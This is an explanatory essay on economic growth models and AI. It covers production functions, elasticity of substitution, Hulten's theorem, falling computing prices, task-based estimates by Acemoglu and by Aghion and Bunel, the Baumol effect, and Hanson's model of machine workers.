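# Economic growth when AI speeds up technology across the whole economy

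## Production, factor shares and the 2 per cent baseline

Economic growth is the increase in the quantity of goods and services that an economy produces. Economists usually measure it with gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of a year's final output, and divide by population to assess living standards. In the United States, GDP per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1870. Economists disagree widely about how artificial intelligence will change that rate. In some models it adds a few tenths of a percentage point, while in others growth keeps speeding up without limit.

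Much of the gap comes from different assumptions about where technology improves. If only computers and software improve quickly (computing-only improvement), growth rises little, because the rest of the economy still improves at the old pace. If technology improves quickly in every industry (economy-wide improvement), growth can rise several-fold. Comparing the two cases requires a few tools from growth theory that are not specific to AI.

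### Output from capital and labour

A production function is a formula for how much an economy can produce from given inputs. The most common one is the Cobb-Douglas function:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is the stock of capital (machines, buildings, software), L is labour, and α is a number between zero and one. Because the two exponents add up to one, doubling both capital and labour doubles output, which economists call constant returns to scale. With α at 0.4, doubling capital alone raises output by only 32 per cent.

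The remaining term, A, is total factor productivity (TFP), or output per unit of capital and labour combined. When A rises, the same capital and labour produce more output. Technology that raises A is general technology, as opposed to technology specific to computing. A cannot be observed directly, so it has to be calculated from other data. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual US release, *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), divides an index of output by an index of combined inputs, so the result includes whatever capital and labour do not account for.

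TFP growth includes much besides inventions. In *The Facts of Economic Growth* (2015), the Stanford economist Charles Jones points out that white men made up 94 per cent of US doctors and lawyers in 1960 and 62 per cent in 2008. He cites an estimate that the better use of talent behind such shifts explains 15 to 20 per cent of the growth in output per worker over the period. TFP growth is therefore not quite the same as technological progress, although many models of AI and growth equate them.

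### Income shares and substitution

The exponent α is also capital's share of national income if firms pay each input what its last unit adds to output. Each unit of capital then earns αY/K, so all K units together earn αY. Labour receives the remaining share, 1−α, and neither share depends on how much capital there is. US data fit this fairly well for half a century. Jones reports that capital's share averaged 34.2 per cent and labour's 65.8 per cent between 1948 and 2000. The capital share then rose to 38.7 per cent by 2012. The usual starting point is therefore a labour share between 0.6 and two-thirds.

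Constant shares are a special property of Cobb-Douglas, and it depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Formally, it is the percentage change in the ratio of capital to labour that firms choose when the relative price of the two changes by 1 per cent. Cobb-Douglas fixes it at one. A more general formula, the constant-elasticity or CES function, allows any value:

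Y = [a × K^ρ + (1−a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (elasticity − 1)/elasticity

An example shows how much this number matters. An economy starts with output of 1 and a capital share of one-third, then adds capital while labour stays fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 2 times the capital | Output with 1,000 times the capital | Capital share with 1,000 times the capital |
|---|---|---|---|
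| 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.50 | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 1.26 | 10 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.30 | 126 | 94% |

The three economies have similar output after capital doubles, but very different output after it increases a thousandfold. With an elasticity of 0.5, even infinite capital could not push output above 1.5, because labour is essential and its supply is limited. Economists use the term "weak links" for essential tasks that improve slowly and so hold back total output. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the standard example of computing. It notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, although nobody has become 100 million times more productive.

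Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the theory, put today's elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at no more than one. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, cite a 2025 estimate by Young of around 0.4 to 0.5. The stability of income shares before 2000 is consistent with an elasticity of one or lower. Trammell and Korinek explain that capital accumulates as output grows and labour does not, so labour is the scarce input, and it is profitable to develop labour-augmenting technology, which lets one worker do the work of several. If effective labour grows in step with capital, the shares stay constant whatever the elasticity. Past stability is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if machines suddenly became far more abundant than labour.

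### Why capital accumulation magnifies technology

Suppose TFP rises by 1.2 per cent. With the same machines and workers, output also rises by 1.2 per cent. People save part of the extra income, and their savings pay for more machines. If the capital share is 0.4, output rises by another 0.48 per cent once the capital stock has also grown by 1.2 per cent. That extra output pays for still more capital, which adds another 0.19 per cent, and so on. In total, output rises by 2 per cent.

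The algebra is short. In growth rates, and per worker, the Cobb-Douglas function becomes:

growth of output = TFP growth + α × growth of capital

Each year the capital stock gains the saved fraction s of output and loses a fraction δ to wear, so capital grows at the rate s × (Y/K) − δ. That rate can stay constant only if Y/K does, which means that capital and output must grow at the same pace. Putting the same growth rate on both sides and solving gives:

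long-run growth per person = TFP growth / (1−α) = TFP growth / labour share

On a balanced growth path, output grows at a constant rate and income shares stay constant. With TFP growth of 1.2 per cent and a labour share of 0.6, output per worker grows at 2 per cent. Output per person grows at the same rate as long as the employed fraction of the population is steady. The multiplier on TFP growth here is 1/0.6, or about 1.67. It depends heavily on the capital share, and would be 5 at a capital share of 0.8.

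Published TFP figures often cause confusion because sources treat capital differently, and the same formula converts between them. For 1987 to 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics splits labour productivity growth of 2.0 per cent a year in the private nonfarm business sector into 0.9 points from TFP, 0.9 from more capital per hour and 0.3 from a more skilled workforce (the parts do not sum exactly because of rounding). For 1948 to 2013, Jones attributes 2.0 points out of 2.5 to TFP and almost nothing to capital. He includes the capital growth that technology induces in TFP's contribution, so his figure is already divided by the labour share. His 2.0 points are equivalent to about 1.3 on the Bureau's measure, and the remaining gap between the two estimates comes from the different periods.

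Dividing by the labour share is exact only if technology improves equally fast in the industries that make machines and in those that don't. Fernald (2016), in *Reassessing Longer-Run U.S. Growth*, separates the two:

growth of output per hour = overall TFP growth + α/(1−α) × TFP growth in investment goods

From late 2004 to mid-2016, overall TFP grew by 0.41 per cent a year and TFP in investment goods by 1.26 per cent. With a capital share of 0.324, the formula implies that output per hour, net of changes in workers' skills, grows by about 1.0 per cent a year in the long run. Treating all sectors alike would give 0.6 per cent, so even in ordinary times growth depends on which sectors improve.

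### The 2 per cent record

A quantity that grows at g per cent a year doubles in roughly 70/g years, which is 35 years at 2 per cent and 7 years at 10 per cent. US income per person, in 2009 dollars, rose nearly 17-fold from around $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014, or four doublings in 144 years. Jones puts average growth from 1870 to 2007 at 2.03 per cent a year, with 1.76 per cent before 1929 and 2.23 per cent after. The Great Depression cut income per person by nearly 20 per cent in four years, but by 1939 the economy had passed its old peak.

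This steadiness is one of the Kaldor facts, the regularities that Nicholas Kaldor described in 1961. In Jones and Romer's (2010) list of them, output per worker and capital per worker both grow at sustained rates, while the return on capital, the ratio of capital to output and the income shares of capital and labour are all stable. Balanced growth reproduces all of these facts, which is a large part of its appeal to growth modellers.

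Growth has been a little less steady than the chart suggests. Fernald found that output per hour grew by 2.76 per cent a year from 1948 to 1973, then by 1.28 per cent until 1995, 2.51 per cent until 2004 and 1.07 per cent until 2015. Income per person grew more smoothly, partly because women and the baby-boom generation entered the workforce just as productivity slowed. Technology also accounts for only part of the 2 per cent. Jones (2023), in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, attributes 1.3 percentage points of growth since the 1950s to TFP (in the magnified units), 0.5 to education and 0.2 to a rising share of people in work.

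Growth stayed on trend even as electric light, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet arrived. Many of these technologies also automated parts of research by improving scientific instruments, a point that Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes from the published version of Jones's essay. In his 2023 paper, Jones suggests that a new general purpose technology every few decades may be what kept growth from slowing, because ideas get harder to find. By the 2010s, doubling the density of computer chips took 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. He also argues that schooling and the share of GDP that goes to research cannot rise forever, and that the part of past growth with a lasting source, population growth, comes to perhaps 0.3 percentage points.

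If he is right, 2 per cent is too high a baseline growth rate for a world without AI. For example, AI might keep growth at 2 per cent when it would otherwise have fallen to 1. AI would then have doubled the growth rate, but the chart would show the same straight line as before.

Over a longer period, growth has sped up. Jones reports that income per person in Western Europe and the United States combined was $590 in the year 1 and $1,240 in 1820, in 1990 dollars. Growth averaged 0.15 per cent a year from 1500 to 1820, 1.24 per cent from 1820 to 1900 and 1.94 per cent from 1900 to 2006. The Industrial Revolution raised the growth rate about eightfold, and Trammell and Korinek see no reason to rule out another rise. Jones calls an acceleration "distinctly possible", though he expects weak links to slow it.

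Every technology of the past 150 years took over some tasks and left the rest to people, so the straight line is good evidence about partial automation but poor evidence about machines that could do nearly everything. The Industrial Revolution shows that growth rates can change a lot, but it is a single case and took generations.

### Level effects and growth effects

A technology can make an economy richer without permanently raising its growth rate. Suppose income starts at 100 and grows at 2 per cent a year. If AI adds 10 per cent to income over the first decade and then nothing more, that is a level effect. If AI permanently raises the growth rate to 3 per cent, that is a growth effect. After ten years, income is about 134 in both cases. After 35 years, it is 220 with the level effect and 281 with the growth effect, and after a century it is about 800 and 1,900.

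Economists could not distinguish these futures with ten years of good data, so a burst of faster growth is not yet evidence of a lasting change. Free software is a clear case of a level effect, because growth would return to its old rate after a one-time gain. In a May 2026 talk with the same title as his essay, Jones estimated that infinite software would make Americans only about 2 per cent richer, since software is 2 per cent of GDP and weak links hold back the rest of the economy.

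### Three meanings of economy-wide improvement

The claim that AI will speed up technology "everywhere" can mean quite different things. The numbers below all use a baseline of 1.2 per cent TFP growth and a capital share of 0.4.

When TFP grows faster in every sector, each industry produces more from all its inputs, including labour. The full multiplier applies, so one extra percentage point of TFP growth raises long-run growth from 2 per cent to about 3.7 per cent.

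**Faster machine improvement in every sector.** Machines such as tractors, lathes and delivery vans get better or cheaper more quickly, while workers improve no faster than before. Only capital's part of production benefits directly, so under Cobb-Douglas an extra percentage point of machine improvement a year raises growth from 2 to about 2.7 per cent. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is below one, this gain fades unless machines also take over new tasks, because labour increasingly limits output.

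AI can speed up research in every field by helping to produce the ideas behind future TFP or future machines. Doubling the pace of TFP growth would raise long-run growth from 2 to 4 per cent if the new pace lasted. Whether it lasts depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. In the theory Jones sets out, long-run growth depends on how fast the number of people searching for ideas grows, so a one-time jump in research effort eventually raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. Growth could stay higher if research effort kept growing, as it might if AI systems did the searching and their number kept multiplying.

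A single model can include all three. In Jones and Tonetti's version, either people or machines can perform each task, each with their own productivity at that task. A separate term multiplies the output of the whole economy, and an equation for new ideas determines how fast both people and machines improve. The claim that technology improves by an extra percentage point a year means something different for each of these parts of the model, and implies a different growth rate.

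## From gains in one sector to growth in the whole economy

Most forecasts of AI's effect on growth begin with a gain in one place, such as cheaper software or faster customer support, and then convert it into a figure for the whole economy. The simplest conversion multiplies the gain by the sector's share of the economy. If an industry accounts for 5 per cent of the economy and becomes 10 per cent more productive, the economy becomes about 0.5 per cent more productive. In 1978, the economist Charles Hulten showed when this shortcut is correct, a result known as Hulten's theorem.

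### Hulten's theorem

growth of total TFP = sum over all sectors of (sector's sales / GDP) × (sector's TFP growth)

If an industry with sales of $50 billion learns to make the same goods with 1 per cent less of every input, it frees labour, machines and materials worth $500 million, which other firms can use to make something else. In a competitive market, an input's price equals the value of what its last unit produces, so the freed inputs yield about $500 million of extra output, whichever firms use them.

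Each sector's weight is its total sales, including sales to other firms, divided by GDP, so the weights add up to more than one. Suppose an economy has one mill and one bakery. The mill sells flour worth 40 to the bakery, and the bakery sells bread worth 100 to households. GDP is 100, so the weights are 0.4 for the mill and 1 for the bakery. If both become 1 per cent more productive, the extra flour raises bread output by 0.4 per cent and the bakery makes 1 per cent more bread from the same inputs, so GDP rises by 1.4 per cent.

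Many calculations use shares of GDP instead, which add up to one. This gives the same answer as long as a sector's productivity means its output, minus the materials it buys, per unit of its own capital and labour. The bakery's 1 per cent gain then counts as 1.67 per cent and has a weight of 0.6. Byrne and Corrado (2017), in *ICT Services and their Prices*, put the US industries that produce information and communication technology (ICT) at about 6 per cent of GDP, a share that has barely changed since 2000. A 10 per cent productivity gain in those industries, measured this way, makes the whole economy 0.6 per cent more productive.

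Hulten's theorem is exact only for very small changes. It weights each sector's productivity gain by the sector's current size, but a large gain changes that size by making the sector's products cheaper. Monopoly pricing also makes the theorem less accurate, because what an input costs no longer matches the value of what it produces. For AI, the size of the change is the bigger problem, since many forecasts involve very large gains in a few kinds of work.

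### Computing that keeps getting cheaper

Hulten's theorem describes TFP, so it leaves out the investment that follows a productivity gain. For computers, this investment matters more than the gain in the computer industry, because firms respond to lower prices by buying far more computing. *Long term implications of the ICT revolution* (Oulton, 2010) models this with two sectors, one for ICT and one for everything else. The model needs both sectors because ICT prices have fallen very fast compared with other prices, and a one-sector model has a single price for all goods.

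Both sectors in the model use the same Cobb-Douglas production function and identical inputs, but TFP grows faster in ICT. Competition therefore makes the price of computing fall relative to other goods at a yearly rate, q, that exactly equals the difference in TFP growth.

Under Cobb-Douglas, computing capital earns a constant share of income. If output per worker grows at the rate g, the value of the computers that each worker uses also grows at g. But the same money buys q per cent more computing each year, so the quantity of computing per worker grows at g + q. For the non-computing sector, the growth equation is then:

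g = m + α × g + β × (g + q)

Here m is TFP growth outside computing, α is the income share of ordinary capital and β is the income share of computing capital. Collecting the terms in g gives (1−α−β) × g = m + β × q. The bracket is the labour share, so:

g = m / labour share + (β / labour share) × q

The first term is the familiar long-run growth rate when all technology improves at the same pace. The second is what falling computer prices add:

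**extra growth = (computing-capital share / labour share) × yearly fall in computing's relative price**

With a computing share of 4 per cent, a labour share of 0.6 and prices falling by 10 per cent a year, extra growth is 0.67 percentage points a year. It lasts only as long as prices keep falling at that pace.

A country that imports all its computers gets the same extra growth from using them as a country that makes them, and their price falls each year relative to the goods it exports. Oulton estimated that the long-run contribution of information and communications technology (ICT) to growth averages about half a percentage point a year across 15 European and 4 other countries. He calculated that countries with low ICT use would gain another 0.2 points if they caught up with the United States and Sweden.

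Byrne and Corrado add purchased ICT services to the computing capital in the formula, because a company that rents servers from a cloud provider benefits from cheaper servers as much as one that owns them. They also add a production effect, because GDP includes the output of computers and software, which grows faster than other output. This effect equals ICT's share of final output multiplied by the fall in ICT's relative price.

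*ICT Prices and ICT Services*, an earlier draft by Byrne and Corrado (2016), shows the arithmetic for the United States. The ratio of ICT income to labour income was 0.113, and ICT prices fell by 9.9 per cent a year relative to other prices between 2004 and 2014. Multiplying these gives 1.1 percentage points a year. The production effect adds 0.3, for a total of 1.4 points. About a quarter of this comes from cloud and other purchased services.

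A contribution of 1.4 points a year from ICT would be most of normal US growth. That is hard to reconcile with growth in output per hour of only about 0.5 per cent a year from 2010 to 2015, the slowest five years since the Second World War. The rest of the economy would have had to subtract almost a full point a year. Byrne and Corrado suggest temporary reasons, including the cost of moving to cloud computing and the aftermath of the financial crisis. But they also found that the industries that increased their use of ICT services most after 2007 had weaker productivity growth afterwards.

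The estimate also depends on new price indexes. In official statistics, ICT prices fell by only about 4 per cent a year in the same decade, and at that rate the contribution from using ICT would be under 0.5 points instead of 1.1. The formula describes the long run, so a few bad years don't disprove it, but 1.4 points looks more like an upper estimate of what computing was adding than a central one.

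### One rate at three scopes

The same formula works for any kind of capital. If the relative price of all machines and buildings falls by 10 per cent a year, the whole capital share replaces the computing share. If TFP grows 10 percentage points faster in every sector, the extra growth is 10 percentage points divided by the labour share. The table uses a labour share of 0.6 and a baseline growth rate of 2 per cent.

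| What improves by an extra 10 per cent a year | Calculation | Extra growth, points a year | Total growth | Years for income to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capital (4% of income) | 0.04 / 0.6 × 10 | 0.67 | 2.7% | 26 |
| All capital (40% of income) | 0.4 / 0.6 × 10 | 6.7 | 8.7% | 8 |
| TFP in all sectors | 10 / 0.6 | 16.7 | 18.7% | 4 |

The improvement rate is the same throughout the table, but the extra growth differs by a factor of 25. A forecaster who sees AI chips get a certain percentage cheaper each year and applies that percentage to all technology moves from the top of the table to the bottom, without any new evidence about other sectors such as farming or health care.

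The table shows long-run rates, which growth reaches gradually because capital takes time to accumulate. When TFP speeds up in all sectors, growth immediately jumps to about 12 per cent a year. If people save a constant fraction of their income and 5 per cent of capital wears out each year, growth takes about ten years to reach 15 per cent, and longer to approach 18.7 per cent. The table also omits the production effect. Counting the improved machines themselves as output would raise the figures for computing and for all capital.

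Machines outside computing have improved in the past too. *Long-Run Implications of Investment-Specific Technological Change* (Greenwood, Hercowitz and Krusell, 1996) attributes most of postwar US growth to better or cheaper capital goods, and the rest to general technology. *How much of economic growth is fueled by investment-specific technological progress?* (Gort, Greenwood and Rupert, 1999) attributes more than half of growth to improvements in equipment and buildings together.

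If half of a 2 per cent growth rate came from this source, the shares in the table imply that capital goods improved by about 1.5 per cent a year relative to other goods. Claiming that all capital will improve by 10 per cent a year, almost seven times as fast, goes much further than claiming that chips will keep improving.

At least one industry has improved at the pace in the bottom row. Jones and Tonetti report that TFP in US computer and electronics manufacturing grew by 12.8 per cent a year from 1987 to 2017, compared with 1.7 per cent in both motor vehicles and retail trade.

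### When tasks are poor substitutes

All three results assume an elasticity of substitution of one, which means that when computing gets 10 per cent cheaper, firms buy about 10 per cent more of it and its income share stays at 4 per cent. With an elasticity of 0.5, they would buy only about 5 per cent more. Computing's share would then halve roughly every 14 years, and its contribution to growth would shrink with it.

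There is some evidence of such a decline. Jones and Tonetti find that the share of US business income paid to information technology rose from about 3.7 per cent to 4.3 per cent in the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent. If prices fall by 10 per cent, the two-sector formula gives 0.72 points of extra growth at the peak share and 0.5 at the current one. However, Byrne and Corrado's broader measure, which includes purchased ICT services, was still rising in 2014, so some of the apparent decline may reflect firms renting computing they used to own.

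When the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is below one, the extra growth from cheaper computing or cheaper capital fades unless machines take over new tasks. When TFP grows faster in all sectors, the extra growth falls only from 16.7 percentage points towards 10, because each worker's output keeps rising with TFP.

**The limit of infinite productivity.** Jones and Tonetti calculate how much output would rise if some tasks became infinitely productive and the rest did not change. Let C be the output of the tasks that AI transforms and R the output of all other tasks. Total output follows the CES function, with σ as the elasticity of substitution between tasks:

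Y^ρ = a × C^ρ + b × R^ρ, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is below one, ρ is negative, so C^ρ goes to zero as C goes to infinity. That leaves:

Y_new = b^(1/ρ) × R

Nobody can observe b directly, but income shares reveal it. Let s be the share of income that goes to the transformed tasks before the change. If every task earns what its last unit adds to output, the remaining tasks earn:

1 − s = b × (R / Y_old)^ρ

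Raising both sides to the power 1/ρ turns the right-hand side into b^(1/ρ) × R / Y_old, which is Y_new / Y_old. Since 1/ρ equals −σ/(1−σ), the result is:

**Y_new / Y_old = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))**

The formula needs only two numbers, σ and the share of income that goes to the group of tasks. At σ = 0.5 the exponent is one, so the gain from a small group is roughly equal to its share.

| Tasks that become infinitely productive | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
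|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 0.7% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| Computing capital (4%) | 1.4% | 1.8% | 4% | 13% |
| Cognitive work (one-third) | 14% | 19% | 50% | 238% |

Cognitive work here means anything a remote worker could do on a computer. Jones and Tonetti assume it accounts for half of labour's income, or a third of GDP. They give the gain at σ = 0.3 as 18 per cent, slightly below the formula's exact value. All of these gains are one-time increases in the level of output. Infinitely productive computing capital adds about as much in total at σ = 0.5 as the Cobb-Douglas formula adds every six years.

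With the same production function and σ = 0.5, Hulten's theorem is nearly accurate for small productivity gains in cognitive work but overstates the effect of large ones. A 10 per cent gain raises output by 3.1 per cent, compared with the theorem's estimate of 3.2. Doubling productivity raises output by 20 per cent, compared with an estimate of 26, and a tenfold increase raises it by 43 per cent, compared with 115. The estimates are too high because they keep cognitive work's weight fixed at one-third, while its share of income shrinks as its output becomes abundant.

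Gains also grow slowly at first and then steeply as AI transforms more of the economy. At σ = 0.3, infinite productivity in a third of the economy raises output by 19 per cent, and in two-thirds of it by 60 per cent. At 95 per cent of the economy, output rises 3.6-fold, and at 99 per cent more than sevenfold. This is why Jones argues that growth cannot accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Economists also call this idea the O-ring theory, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

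The weight these small numbers deserve depends first on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.3. They cite a 2022 review of many studies, by Gechert and colleagues, that argues for a mean elasticity of 0.3 between capital and labour, and a 2021 estimate by Oberfield and Raval of 0.5 to 0.7. The elasticity between tasks should be lower than these figures, because the estimates also include firms replacing labour with capital by automating tasks. Still, the range is wide enough to matter, since moving σ from 0.3 to 0.5 raises the gain for cognitive work from 19 to 50 per cent.

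The formula also assumes that every worker and machine stays in its current job. If AI did all cognitive work at no cost, the people who do it today could move to other tasks. In the extreme case where they and their equipment were just as productive in those tasks, the exponent would be 1/(1−σ) instead of σ/(1−σ). The gain from infinitely productive cognitive work would then be 78 per cent at σ = 0.3 and 125 per cent at σ = 0.5. For software, the gain at σ = 0.5 would be 4 per cent instead of 2 per cent.

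Accountants need time to retrain as electricians, so the true figure lies between the two, and it is closer to the higher one after a generation than after five years. The speed of retraining therefore matters almost as much as σ. Under any of these assumptions, though, the gain from transforming a third of the economy is finite, and the gain in the software example is small.

### Adding up all the exposed tasks

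AI does not affect just one industry. To estimate its total effect, an economist can apply Hulten's theorem task by task and add the results. Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did this in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel repeated the exercise the same year with different inputs. Both use this formula:

TFP gain = share of GDP in exposed tasks × fraction profitable to automate × average cost saving × labour share

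A task is exposed if AI could perform it or help with it. The first two factors multiply to the weight of the tasks that AI actually changes, as in Hulten's theorem. The last two give the productivity gain on those tasks, because a saving on labour costs has to be scaled down to a saving on all costs. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets the two groups of inputs side by side:

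| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Fraction profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour share, adjusted for exposure | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |
| TFP gain per year, points | 0.07 | 0.68 | about 10 |

The tenfold gap comes from several inputs that are multiplied together, so moderate disagreements about each become a large disagreement about the total. Putting Aghion and Bunel's exposure figure into Acemoglu's calculation triples his result to 0.2 percentage points a year. Changing only the profitable fraction gives 0.14, and changing only the cost saving gives 0.1. On a logarithmic scale, exposure accounts for almost half of the gap and profitability for a third, while the labour share hardly matters.

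The dispute is therefore mostly about how much work AI will change, rather than how much it saves on each task. Acemoglu's first two inputs multiply to 4.6 per cent, which *Forecasts of AI growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists as the share of all tasks that AI affects within ten years. Aghion and Bunel's equivalent is 30 per cent. The total cost savings on the affected tasks are much closer, at 14 per cent for Acemoglu and 23 per cent for Aghion and Bunel.

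Both sets of inputs date from 2024. AI systems have since become much more capable, so more tasks are exposed and a larger fraction of them is worth automating. Firms may still adopt AI slowly, but 4.6 per cent is now hard to defend as a forecast for a decade. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) treats the inputs as scenarios instead, and the MIT Stone Center converts its results for the years to 2030 into TFP growth of 0.12 to 2.1 percentage points a year.

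The formula also assumes a one-off cost saving, which the economists spread over ten years. The resulting yearly figure does not cover growth after the decade ends, so both estimates are level effects.

Suppose instead that costs on Acemoglu's 4.6 per cent of tasks fell by the same proportion every year, as the price of computing has for decades. His inputs would then give 0.66 points a year, as long as those tasks kept their share of spending. That is almost the same as Aghion and Bunel's result, so whether the saving happens once or recurs each year matters as much as all the other inputs together.

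Jones and Tonetti's theory gives a reason to take recurring gains seriously. In their model, a firm automates a task when a machine becomes as cheap as a worker, so the switch itself saves nothing. All the gains come later, as the machine keeps improving and the worker does not. An average saving of 27 per cent can only arise if AI was already much cheaper than workers when firms adopted it, or if it improved afterwards. A study that measures savings shortly after adoption could miss most of the eventual gain.

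The calculation also leaves out any effect of AI on research, which may make the estimate too low. If AI helps people find new ideas, productivity can rise even in tasks that don't use AI. The formula can also make the estimate too high, because it multiplies savings by today's weights and so leaves out weak links. This makes little difference at Acemoglu's values, but it would matter a good deal if AI cut the cost of half of all tasks by 90 per cent.

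### Slow sectors and the Baumol effect

Productivity grows faster in some sectors than in others, and each sector's share of spending changes over time. When cars get cheaper to make but haircuts do not, hairdressers' wages still have to keep up with wages in car factories, or hairdressers would leave for other jobs. Haircuts therefore become more expensive relative to cars. If people do not cut back on them much, haircuts take a growing share of spending, and overall productivity growth slows towards the rate in hairdressing. This is called the Baumol effect, after the economist William Baumol.

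In a simple example, two sectors each have half of total spending, and productivity grows by 5 per cent a year in one and 1 per cent in the other. Total growth starts at 3 per cent a year. If consumers' elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5, spending on the fast sector falls by about 2 per cent a year relative to spending on the slow one. After 35 years, the fast sector's share is down to a third and total growth is 2.3 per cent. After 70 years, growth is 1.8 per cent, and it eventually approaches 1 per cent. With an elasticity of one, the shares would never change and growth would stay at 3 per cent.

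In general, relative spending shifts by (1 − elasticity) × the difference in productivity growth, so the fast sector's weight shrinks faster when that difference is larger.

Francesco Filippucci, Peter Gal and Matthias Schief of the OECD applied this to AI in *Miracle or Myth?*. They start with Acemoglu's method but calculate the gains sector by sector, combining savings on individual tasks with each sector's exposure to AI and likely adoption of it. They estimate that AI would add 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the next decade.

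Gains range from as little as 0.1 percentage points in farming, fishing and mining to as much as 3 in ICT, finance and professional services. The abstract describes these figures as cumulative over the decade, but they fit the overall estimate of 0.9 points a year only if they are yearly rates. If the largest sector gain were 3 points over ten years, or about 0.3 a year, no weighted average of the sectors could reach 0.9.

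In a second step, Filippucci and colleagues let prices, spending and employment respond to these unequal gains. They use a model from David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi, who extended Hulten's theorem to changes large enough to alter sectors' weights in the economy. The Baumol effect reduces the total gain, especially when consumers are unwilling to substitute between sectors and when workers and capital cannot easily move. If AI lets banks do their current work with half the staff, the economy gains much more when the other half can find useful work in nursing or construction. If they stay in banking, the extra financial services they produce sell at ever lower prices and add little.

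The shrinking share of fast-growing sectors probably reduces total growth only modestly within ten years. Suppose the knowledge-intensive sectors make up 30 per cent of the economy and gain 3 points a year, while the rest gains 0.1. The whole economy then gains about 1 point a year at first. With an elasticity of 0.5 and workers who move freely, the fast sectors' share falls to 27 per cent after a decade, and the total gain falls to about 0.9 points a year. The slow movement of workers and capital could reduce the total by more than that in the short run. According to himaginary, Japan's gain with high AI adoption is close to those of the United States, Germany, Britain and Canada, but Japan's gain falls the most when the model includes adjustment frictions and differences between sectors.

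Later OECD work by Filippucci, Gal, Schief and Katharina Laengle covers the G7 economies. It estimates that AI would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth if adoption is slow, and up to 1.3 points if adoption is fast and AI's capabilities expand, as Conversable Economist reports. Labour productivity in the G7 grew by 0.6 per cent a year from 2014 to 2023, so the high estimate would triple that rate. These estimates include the effect of the extra investment that TFP growth brings about. Dividing the earlier TFP estimate of 0.3 to 0.9 points by a labour share of 0.6 adds that effect and gives 0.5 to 1.5 points, which is broadly consistent with the G7 estimates.

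Over longer periods, the Baumol effect can dominate. Jones and Tonetti consider an economy in which machines become infinitely productive at 95 per cent of tasks but can never do the other 5 per cent. Their examples of work that people might keep for decades include running a kindergarten class, rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Output rises a great deal during the transition, but growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining work.

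None of this would happen if TFP rose equally fast in every sector. Relative prices would not change, each sector would keep its share of spending, and there would be no slow sector for demand to shift towards. The OECD's sector estimates are far from equal, ranging from 0.1 to 3 points.

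## Hanson's model with separate rates for computing and general technology

Oulton's formula gives computing its own rate of improvement, but people still do every job in his model. *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, by the economist Robin Hanson, keeps the separate rate and adds machines that can take over human work. Growth in Hanson's model depends on how fast computers improve, how fast all other technology improves, and how much of the economy each kind of progress affects.

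Hanson at first doubted that very fast growth was near. In June 1998, he argued in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) that cheap computing alone would run into bottlenecks, such as the slow and costly training of people who understand both computers and the field that uses them. He thought a technology could bring very fast growth only if it improved almost every form of capital, and he expected all new technologies combined to take about a century and a half to do that. Four months later, he announced the model in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (Hanson, 1998) and wrote that growth could easily rise tenfold or more.

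The focus shifted to labour, for reasons Hanson explains in his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*. A breakthrough in one small sector, such as farming or energy, does little for total output, whereas every industry pays wages.

### Output, computers and machine workers

The production function is Cobb-Douglas with three inputs:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

Y is world output, A is general technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. Hanson sets α at 0.25, far below the usual labour share of about 0.6, because K includes education and training, which leaves α to cover only raw labour. He sets β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02.

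The exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only about 70 per cent. The missing 0.23 works like the share of an input in fixed supply, such as land. Hanson chose a sum below one because if the exponents added up to one, growth would accelerate without limit once machines replaced workers.

The price of computers, P, is measured in ordinary goods and falls at a steady rate q. Hanson assumes that this price halves every two years, which makes q equal to ln 2 / 2, or 34.7 per cent a year. This is a continuous rate, equivalent to a fall of 29 per cent over a full year. His growth rates are also continuous, so growth of 45 per cent means output rises by 57 per cent over a year.

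Labour is the sum of human workers and machine workers, who do the same jobs equally well. A machine worker costs the same as an ordinary computer. Whether anyone builds one depends on what it can earn. The owner of a computer has to earn interest on the purchase price and also make up for the computer's falling value, so each computer must bring in:

(interest rate + q) × P

At an interest rate of 6 per cent, a $10,000 computer has to earn about $4,070 a year. A machine worker earns the wage of the person it replaces. If that wage is below the required amount, firms build ordinary computers but no machine workers.

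Before the switch, wages in the model rise by about 2.8 per cent a year while the price of computers falls by 34.7 per cent, so the gap between them closes by 37.5 per cent a year. A machine worker that costs 1,000 times too much to be profitable becomes profitable after about 18 years. Trammell and Korinek credit Hanson with the point that rising wages would eventually make such machines profitable even if they never got cheaper, though this would take almost 250 years at 2.8 per cent a year.

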